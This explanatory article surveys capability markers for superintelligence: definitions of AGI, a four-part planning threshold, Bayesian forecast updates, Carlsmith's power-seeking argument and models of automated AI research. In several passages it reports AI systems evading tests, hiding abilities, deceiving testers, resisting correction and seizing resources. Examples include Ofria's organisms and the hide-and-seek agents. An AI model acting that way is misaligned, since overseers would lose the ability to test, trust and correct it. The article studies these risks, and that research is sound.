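# Which capabilities would show that AI is close to superintelligence?

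## What a capability marker is and how it changes a forecast

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. On stricter definitions, it would also outperform whole organisations. Forecasters disagree about when it might arrive and about what evidence would change their minds. A capability marker is an ability that, once an AI system shows it, should change a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive or how much harm AI will do.

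Some forecasters watch for AI that does AI research, others for AI that copes with unfamiliar surroundings, and others for effects on jobs and output. Another possible marker, which needs the most explanation, is an AI agent that acts in a complex environment with other actors and forms new plans with many steps.

### Agents, AGI and superintelligence

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, sees the results and chooses its next actions in pursuit of a goal. A program that looks for a fault in a company's software, tries a repair, reads the error message and tries again is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops is barely one. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) describes it more exactly as a combination of dynamics (how the situation changes with time and with the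 agent's actions, and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function, which is a rule that scores each change. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal if all goes well.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ on which people. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), mean a well-educated adult, and they compare AI systems with that standard across ten domains that psychologists already test in people, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by the AI-testing organisation METR in its history of the term, defines AGI as systems that beat humans "at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for systems at the level of top experts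 in essentially everything, which he compares to a large collection of such experts combined. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts the popular definitions into three families, based on learning in open settings, likeness to human cognition, and economic usefulness, and attributes claims that AGI is already here to confusion among them.

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a higher and more concrete standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. It must do so in virtually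 all fields, which rules out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

This definition lets the experts use only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, the human standard would keep rising as people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test of "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because it is even more demanding. They treat intelligence as a continuum, so a system that performed at expert level in every area, but no better, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence.

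U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. A system need only match human performance across most domains, pursue broad objectives for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. This definition already includes planning in a complex environment, so the appearance of an agent that can do this could hardly be an early sign of superintelligence.

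Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but accounts differ on which systems it would ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) paraphrases this threshold as exceeding human ability. Both accounts also include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

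The term "superintelligence" is even less reliable in official American usage. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A US government document that uses the phrase may therefore mean AI of any kind.

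The DeepMind definition works best for judging markers because it leaves a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A marker can give warning only if AI reaches it before the end of that gap.

These choices directly affect timelines, a forecaster's probabilities for when a given level of AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the target moved the date by 69 years, though the later date also requires employers to put the machines to use.

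### The planning threshold in four parts

"An agent that makes new long plans in a complex world" is too vague to test. It combines four requirements, and a system could meet some without the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, so even a two-step errand qualifies. Longer plans are harder because errors accumulate. If each step works 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the whole plan, a ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 37%. An agent that completes a hundred steps more often than that either makes very few mistakes or notices and repairs them. To test this, the steps must depend on one another, since a hundred unrelated chores are not a plan. A tester can then lengthen the chain and record where the success rate drops.

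Then there is the environment, which has to change while the agent works and has to contain other actors. Genewein and colleagues' notion of an environment is broad enough to include both shifting conditions and other minds. Other actors matter because they respond. A supplier raises the price after noticing that the buyer is desperate, or a rival copies the product. A plan that would work in a passive world then fails, and the agent has to predict what others want and will do, and to revise when it guesses wrong. The natural test is to alter the conditions or the other actors' behaviour halfway through and see whether the plan changes sensibly. (Whether many agents together might themselves add up to a superintelligence is a separate matter.)

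Novelty is the hardest part to check. A novel plan here means a sequence of steps that nobody gave the system and that it could not have copied from its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar idea, "on-the-spot" reasoning, which is needed for problems that learned habits, schemas and scripts cannot solve alone. A plan can be novel in this sense even if others have made it before, as when a child works out how to reach a high shelf by stacking boxes. Novelty is hard to check in AI because the training data may include much of the internet, and outsiders usually cannot search it. Testers can avoid this problem by building environments after the model's training has ended and keeping them private. They also have to inspect the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test, because an engineer may have written part of the plan into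 it. Even then, someone has to decide how much a plan must differ from familiar ones to count as new, and there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

The last condition is generality, which means that one system must do all of this in many fields. The condition is needed because a narrow system such as AlphaGo can largely meet the others. Within the rules of Go, it makes long plans against an opponent who responds, and it finds moves of its own, but few people would take a Go program for a sign of approaching superintelligence. To test generality, a tester would run the same model in the same harness across unrelated environments, without rebuilding anything in between.

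An overall intelligence score is a poor substitute for that test. On the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Yet both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, an ability that would presumably help an agent carry out a plan lasting months. Planning is one of five abilities in one of the scale's ten equally weighted domains, so a system that failed at it completely would lose at most a tenth of the total.

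### How a marker moves a forecast

Suppose that a tester reports an agent which passes on all four counts. How far should a forecast move? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer once the forecaster has supplied three numbers: the probability of superintelligence being near before the news, the probability of seeing the marker if it is near, and the probability of seeing the marker if it is not. With a vertical bar for "given that", the rule reads:

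P(near | marker) = P(marker | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(marker | near) × P(near) + P(marker | not near) × P(not near)]

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that superintelligence is near, meaning within five years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the marker would have appeared by now if superintelligence is near, and a 20% chance if it is not.

Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit what the forecaster knew beforehand. Superintelligence is near in 100 of them, and 80 of those show the marker. It is not near in the other 900, but 180 of those also show the marker. If she sees the marker, she is in one of 260 worlds, and superintelligence is near in 80 of them, so her forecast rises from 10% to about 31%. If the marker has not appeared, she is in one of the other 740 worlds. Superintelligence is near in only 20 of those, so her forecast drops to about 3%.

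Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the marker would appear 60% of the time even with superintelligence far off, perhaps because there is an easy way to produce the ability that doesn't lead to further advances. Then 540 of the 900 distant worlds show it, and the forecast after seeing it is 80 ÷ 620, or about 13%. The ability is as impressive as before and just as likely to accompany superintelligence, but it is now almost no evidence that superintelligence is near, because it is also common in worlds where superintelligence is not coming soon.

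How far a marker should move a forecast depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 4 in the first case (80 to 20) and 1.33 in the second (80 to 60). Arguments about markers tend to focus on how hard the task looks, but the disputed quantity is usually the probability of seeing the marker when superintelligence is not close. That probability is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger one. Two forecasters who both start at 10% can agree on every detail of a demonstration and still end at 31% and 13% because they disagree about that probability. Starting points matter too, since someone who began at 1% and accepted the ratio of 4 would reach only about 4%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, and differences in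 these estimates can produce such disagreement without anyone reasoning badly.

The rule also means that if seeing the marker would raise our forecaster's estimate, not seeing it must lower it. She expected to see the marker in 26% of her worlds, and the average of 31% and 3%, weighted by 26% and 74%, is her original 10%. A second marker with the same ratio would raise her forecast from 31% to 64% if it were independent evidence, but it should not change her forecast at all if every system that shows one ability also shows the other.

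### Three demands on a marker

The first requirement for a good marker is that it should be likely to appear if superintelligence is near and unlikely otherwise. The four-part threshold helps meet this requirement because a system must satisfy all four conditions. A shortcut that produces long plans may not produce new ones, and each added condition rules out some of the ways to pass without general ability.

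A marker must also come early enough to act on, and every added condition delays it. Bayes' rule does not account for this delay. The most discriminating marker would be superintelligence itself, but it would give no warning. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. Broad productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. The researchers doubt that AI will repeat such a long delay, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at a rising pace, would shorten the useful warning further. How early a marker must come depends on the response, since a company can halt a training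 run in a day but a treaty takes years.

Finally, people must be able to recognise the marker when it appears, because errors in recognition weaken the evidence. With the same invented 80% and 20%, if testers correctly report the marker 90% of the time when it is there and wrongly report it 10% of the time when it is not, a positive report raises the forecast from 10% to about 24%. Knowing for certain that the marker was there would have raised it to 31%. Sarma and colleagues ask for concrete, observable triggers and suggest two: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. An outside tester could check the software projects, but the share of automated research is much harder to see from outside, and Sarma and colleagues concede that the companies themselves are best placed to track it.

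### Timing and danger

So far the hypothesis has been about when superintelligence will arrive. A marker of danger is evidence about a different hypothesis, that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the same observation can be strong evidence for one and weak evidence for the other. For example, a model that helped an amateur make a pathogen would be alarming, but it would be weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could count as AGI on an economic definition and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. They also expect that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may arrive before AGI on any definition.

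The risk from superintelligence within five years is the chance that it arrives in that time multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, another invented figure, the marker that raised the forecast of arrival from 10% to 31% raises this risk from 2% to about 6%. But the test may also give reason to change the 20%. If the agent that passed had also deceived its testers, the figure should go up. If it had planned brilliantly and stopped when told to, the figure might reasonably go down, even though superintelligence would be expected sooner. This calculation also leaves out the harm that weaker systems could do.

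The alternative test in the Sanders–Casar bill is a marker of danger in this sense, since a system could meet it without exceeding people at most tasks. The same is true of "strategically superhuman" agents, described in the LessWrong essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. An agent that meets all four parts of the planning threshold could be a marker of both danger and closeness to superintelligence, because making new plans while other actors respond is a large part of most difficult jobs and is also what a system would need to get its way against people trying to stop it. A forecaster who thinks such agents could exist decades before superintelligence might, on seeing one, raise her estimate of the danger without changing her timelines.

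## The case for planning agents as the threshold

Most people who treat planning agents as the threshold worry about AI taking power from humans. They think a system becomes dangerous in a new way once it can pursue goals in the real world through its own plans, however it scores on tests of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the arguments, calls this the Problem of Power-Seeking. This argument is about danger and doesn't establish a timeline.

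### What the supporters would watch for

The most detailed version is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It describes systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model covers the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A rough test of strategic awareness is whether the system can predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it uses those predictions in its plans.

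A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner in this sense only if it writes the plan to advance some objective. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith's threshold differs from the four-part one in that it adds an understanding of power and drops generality, because a specialized system could do enough damage, for instance one that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself. He deliberately set the threshold low, so some systems above it would be harmless. He hasn't heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger, and he doubts that one exists.

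*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which was online by February 2025, sets a much higher threshold: a "strategically superhuman" agent, which is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would need the skills of leading chief executives, generals and statesmen. These include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while adjusting them as things change. It would not need to be able to solve a Rubik's Cube, since it could pay somebody to do it. The essay's boldest claim is that AI agents will not pose existential risks (risks of destroying humanity's long-term potential) until they reach human level at strategy, and will probably do so soon afterwards. If that is right, a lack of human-level strategic ability is better evidence that AI agents do not yet pose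 such risks than a lack of most other capabilities would be.

One commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with little money would not defeat anyone. The author replied that such an agent would not count, because the definition covers what an agent can do in its situation, including with its resources. That answers the objection but makes the marker harder to test. The same model could be strategically superhuman with $10 billion and harmless without it, so a laboratory test of the model alone would not show whether it meets the definition once deployed.

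In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He locates the danger where all three are high, a combination he says only humans have had so far. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy, including flexible long-range planning, was lagging behind the other two, but he expected engineers to close the planning gap without a breakthrough. In the chapter *At the threshold*, he gave an 85% chance that planning would reach human level by combining current methods with other known techniques, and a 5% chance that it would take new ones. For a world model, the ability to predict how one's surroundings will behave, he put the chance of needing new techniques at 30%. On those numbers, carrying out long plans in a tidy environment would be weak evidence that the other capabilities were coming. Success in a messy environment would be stronger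 evidence, because it also requires a world model.

### From planning to power

Carlsmith ranks planning above knowledge because planning is a very general way of getting a chosen result, especially in a complicated and unfamiliar environment that allows little trial and error. Selling a product, running a series of experiments and winning an election all involve planning, and so do many of the smaller jobs within them. A chemistry library contains more information than any chemist remembers, but running a laboratory also requires someone to compare possible actions by their likely results and choose among them. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build systems that can make these choices.

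He has some doubt that valuable work requires planners. He could not tell whether AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft well, was really planning, even though people might have expected the game to require high-level planning. He thinks people have often been wrong when they claimed that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Planning might also be spread across several systems. He imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings and a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. Together these programs run the company, although none of them has that as its goal. A tester looking for planning would have to examine the whole system as well as each model in it.

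An agent whose plans involve people has to model them, including its supervisors. A model good enough to predict when a customer will complain can probably also predict when a supervisor will object and what would reassure her.

Novel plans make supervision harder still. Overseers prepare for the moves they can imagine, but Carlsmith expects an agent well above human level in some field to consider options that no human would and to understand physical or social dynamics that people don't. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly because they know the physical principles behind each part. Developers have no comparable understanding of a large neural network, which they obtain by training and then study by experiment. An unforeseen plan can still do what the designers wanted, as when AlphaGo played well using some moves its designers had not foreseen. It becomes dangerous when the agent's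 objective differs from the one they intended.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testing probably won't catch such differences. By their account, any sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and empirical tests are unlikely to expose this. They conclude that governments should forbid developers from building such agents and tightly control the resources needed to make them. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

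Carlsmith retells a case in which a test failed even though nothing was scheming. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the simulated organisms he was studying reproduced. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them escaped deletion. These were very simple programs, shaped by selection and incapable of planning. An agent that understood why people were testing it could do the same on purpose, and it could hide its planning ability as easily as its aims. An AI's failure on a test of planning would then be weaker evidence that it can't plan than it appears to be.

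The argument's last step is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful. Carlsmith's list of these steps, taken from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. He applies the idea only to planners whose objectives are already wrong in some way. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A but not town B. That does harm, but people can notice and fix it. If the system also plans and understands its situation, it may see that extra computing power would help it serve town A and that engineers coming to correct it would interfere.

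The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this falls far short of proving the argument's conclusion. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might have similar scruples. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to show mathematically that most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, but Thorstad does not think their results close the gap between these claims.

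Carlsmith's report offers a partial reply. People hold back from seeking power partly because their rivals are about as capable as they are, and partly because of laws, ethics and the effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, for example, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This accounts for the observation that humans are not all tyrants. It works less well for the bank robbery example, where someone declines power that would be easy to take but would harm others. The dispute over that case depends on how badly training is likely to distort an agent's goals.

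Thorstad's evidence here is thin. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But the model only had to answer a question, not carry out a plan, and Thorstad observes that a system which wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. The answer shows that the model can recognise the right thing to do. The behaviour of agents pursuing a goal would be much better evidence.

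His logical point still holds, however. Planning ability makes it possible for an agent to notice that power is useful and pursue it, but does not determine whether the agent will do so or how far it will go.

### Six probabilities

In Carlsmith's estimate, much depends on those further steps. He splits the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The last column below repeats the calculation with the first two premises treated as certain.

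| Premise | Probability | Running product | With the first two certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 40% |
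| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 26% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

If a tester found a system that had all three properties beyond doubt, that would settle the first premise and nearly settle the second. The estimated risk would roughly double, from about 5% to about 10%. To reach 50%, each of the other four premises would need a probability of about 84%, which the finding would not justify. Carlsmith doubts the middle premises for other reasons. Training that punishes visible power-seeking might work quite well. Developers would have strong reasons not to release a system that they could not trust. And a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina,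 is still far from the end of human control, and might provoke recalls, new laws or an international ban.

The 10% is probably lower than the figure Carlsmith would have given on learning that sufficiently advanced systems had been developed. He says that assuming this would raise his estimate. His figures for the later premises also cover worlds in which such systems arrive only shortly before 2070, whereas systems that arrived in the 2020s would leave four decades for those premises to come true. But any further increase has to come from views about training, deployment and the human response, and a demonstration of planning provides little evidence about those.

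He is also unsure of all these numbers. The total is about 1% with optimistic inputs and about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first two premises alone could not have taken the product above 9.9%, so he had presumably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

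*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports how forecasters with strong general track records judged the same premises. Multiplying their median answers gives about a 10% chance of the trillion-dollar damage, close to Carlsmith's 14%, but about a 0.5% chance of the complete disempowerment of humanity, against his 5.4%. He thinks trillion-dollar damage has a 40% chance of growing into a permanent loss of control, while the forecasters' figures imply about 5%. Their main disagreement is therefore about what happens well past the planning threshold, and it would remain even if both sides watched the same agent pass the same tests and then do the same damage.

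Some reviewers think the format itself lowers estimates. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to framing the question as whether people will avoid a catastrophe, rather than whether they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. In the second framing, many steps must go right for people to be safe. Carlsmith anticipated the related worry that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. These are good reasons to treat 5% as a low estimate, but they don't show that the appearance of a planning agent should more than double the risk.

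### Hide-and-seek and Diplomacy

Some of the abilities that make up the threshold have already appeared in games. In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned one for touching the objects. Carlsmith recounts that the hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp into the room and lock it in place before the seekers could reach it. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp in advance.

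Carlsmith uses this experiment as a simple example of agents discovering that resources are worth controlling. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp and took it only to keep it from their opponents. But he isn't sure how much the agents were planning, and that is a problem for the planning threshold. They learned through repeated play, while his argument for the value of planning is about environments that leave little room for trial and error. If agents that barely plan can learn to seize resources, some of the behaviour that the threshold is supposed to warn about may appear before AI reaches it. The experiment also can't show whether such behaviour survives attempts to prevent it, because the researchers didn't try to prevent it. They seem to have designed the game to find out whether tool use would emerge.

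Three years later, Meta's Cicero came closer to meeting the requirement about other actors. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises aren't binding, so a player who can't judge the others' intentions will usually lose. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do, and chose Cicero's moves based on those predictions. The language model then wrote messages to support those moves. Meta reported that in 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

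In 2022, Meta's Cicero negotiated with people and planned around their responses. Anyone who had named that ability as the marker in 2018 would have had to say that the marker had been reached. Few forecasters would have accepted that, and the usual reply is that Cicero and the hide-and-seek agents were both narrow. Diplomacy has fixed rules, a short list of legal moves and a clear way to win, and Meta's engineers built Cicero's planner for that one game. Neither system had a model of the world outside its game, so both lacked strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, and both fail the generality part of Aguirre's test.

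The reply is sound, because engineers can build a good player of one game whether or not general AI is close. Cicero's success should therefore have shortened timelines only a little. But the reply also makes the threshold depend mostly on generality. AI could already plan against opponents who respond in 2022, in an environment simple enough for engineers to prepare the system for it. A forecaster who still uses the planning threshold has to say beforehand how varied the environments must be and how little engineers may prepare the system for them. Otherwise she can dismiss any later success as narrow too.

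### A threshold on a sliding scale

Another objection is that planning has no threshold. There is a continuous range between a thermostat, which doesn't plan, and a general, who does. Carlsmith agrees that strategic awareness and similarity to human planning both come in degrees. He lists vagueness about these concepts among the most likely ways his argument could mislead people. They may show that a claim holds for weak planners and then assume it holds for strong ones.

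One answer is to replace the single threshold with a scale. Osogami's position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) does this for regulation, tying the rules to how far an agent operates on its own. A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, is another graded measure, though a long task need not require much planning. A forecaster can use a scale by deciding in advance how much each level should change her estimate. An agent that can carry out a month-long plan can almost certainly carry out a week-long one, so she should consider how surprising each new level is given the ones already reached. If progress is steady, a new level will often be hardly surprising.

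That works for forecasts, but governments and companies still need a point at which to act, and a scale doesn't provide one. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* offers the level of the best human groups as a natural choice. Its commenters noticed that this level moves, because people with better AI tools become better strategists. One suggested that humanity might stay safe by keeping its own abilities ahead of AI's. The author thought this possible in principle but did not rely on it, because AI agents could adopt many of the same improvements. If the commenter is right, an agent that would have outplayed every government in 2020 might be manageable in 2030, and no one could tell from its planning score alone whether it had reached the threshold.

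## The case for automated AI research as the signal

Other forecasters would watch for AI that does AI research. Skilled researchers are scarce and slow to train. If AI systems could do the whole job, a company could get more researchers by running more copies of a program, and the years between AGI and superintelligence might shrink to months. Automated research would help bring about superintelligence, whereas an agent's ability to plan well is mostly evidence of how far AI has already come. Automated research is therefore mainly a sign of how soon superintelligence might arrive, and a system could do it without ever having negotiated with anyone or faced a rival.

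Growth in research effort could speed up abruptly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI's growth rate has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

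### From Good's machine to a feedback condition

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that in 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could rewrite itself, with each version smarter than the last and better at making the next. The article compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing itself millions of times and within days overtook the earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten the best human players. The comparison is only partly apt. Good's machine would improve the method by which it learned, whereas engineers wrote AlphaGo Zero's method, and playing Go well didn't help the program improve it.

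Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute this. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A self-sustaining acceleration requires more than that, because progress has to keep speeding up even if nobody adds people, chips or any other outside input. Automation might not lead to it, since ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. (They keep "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Their self-sustaining acceleration is closer to the usual meaning.)

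Tom Davidson published an early formal model of how automating AI research could speed up AI progress in 2023. It covered spending on computing power and research into better chips and software, and it allowed for partial automation. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that software improvements alone could plausibly keep AI progress accelerating. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to estimate how fast and how far this acceleration would go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

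Much depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency doubles when developers can get the same result from half the computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far. Doubling that effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient if r is 1.5, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before it. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. This ratio is about 0.79 for r = 1.5, so progress accelerates, and about 1.35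 for r = 0.7, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses human history to illustrate the case in which progress accelerates. When the population doubled, people could farm twice as much and also thought of better ways to farm, so food production more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner.

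If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under five years. Real software must run into limits before that. Davidson and Houlden assume the limits lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above software's efficiency when AI takes over the research, which leaves room for roughly 20 to 53 doublings. They estimate a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research, about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. They calculated these figures by sampling at random from ranges they chose themselves, so the results are only as reliable as those ranges.

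Some of this compression doesn't require r to be above one. In their model, AI progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its earlier speed when AI takes over the research. An eightfold jump would produce a burst of progress even if r were 0.7, though the burst would then fade. So even a forecaster who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion could have good reason to shorten her timelines after seeing fully automated research.

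The value of r is uncertain. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree mainly because existing estimates come from flawed data and models. The reliability of automated research as a marker depends heavily on r. Superintelligence would usually follow soon after automated research if r is well above one, but would often still be distant if r is well below one.

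### What limited computing power does

The calculation above leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows and the number of chips doesn't, more and more researchers will have to wait to run their experiments.

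A simple way to allow for this is to assume that doubling the AI researchers multiplies useful research effort by only 2^a, where a is less than one. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r times a exceeds one. If a is 0.5, an r of 1.5 is no longer enough. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes twelve.

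| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, effort counts in full | 12 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 40 |
| r = 1.5, a = 0.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 77 |
| r = 0.7, effort counts in full | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |

Nobody knows the value of a. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing, using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Better software eases the shortage of computing somewhat, because it reduces the computing needed to train a test model of a given ability. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, so some of the best new methods might be of little use until somebody builds a larger computing cluster. Data could also run short.

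Developers can also buy more chips, and better AI brings in the revenue to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, but they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. Computing capacity also depends on electricity supplies and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

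### What the laboratories report

The companies have the most direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with roughly two thirds at AL3 and none at AL5.

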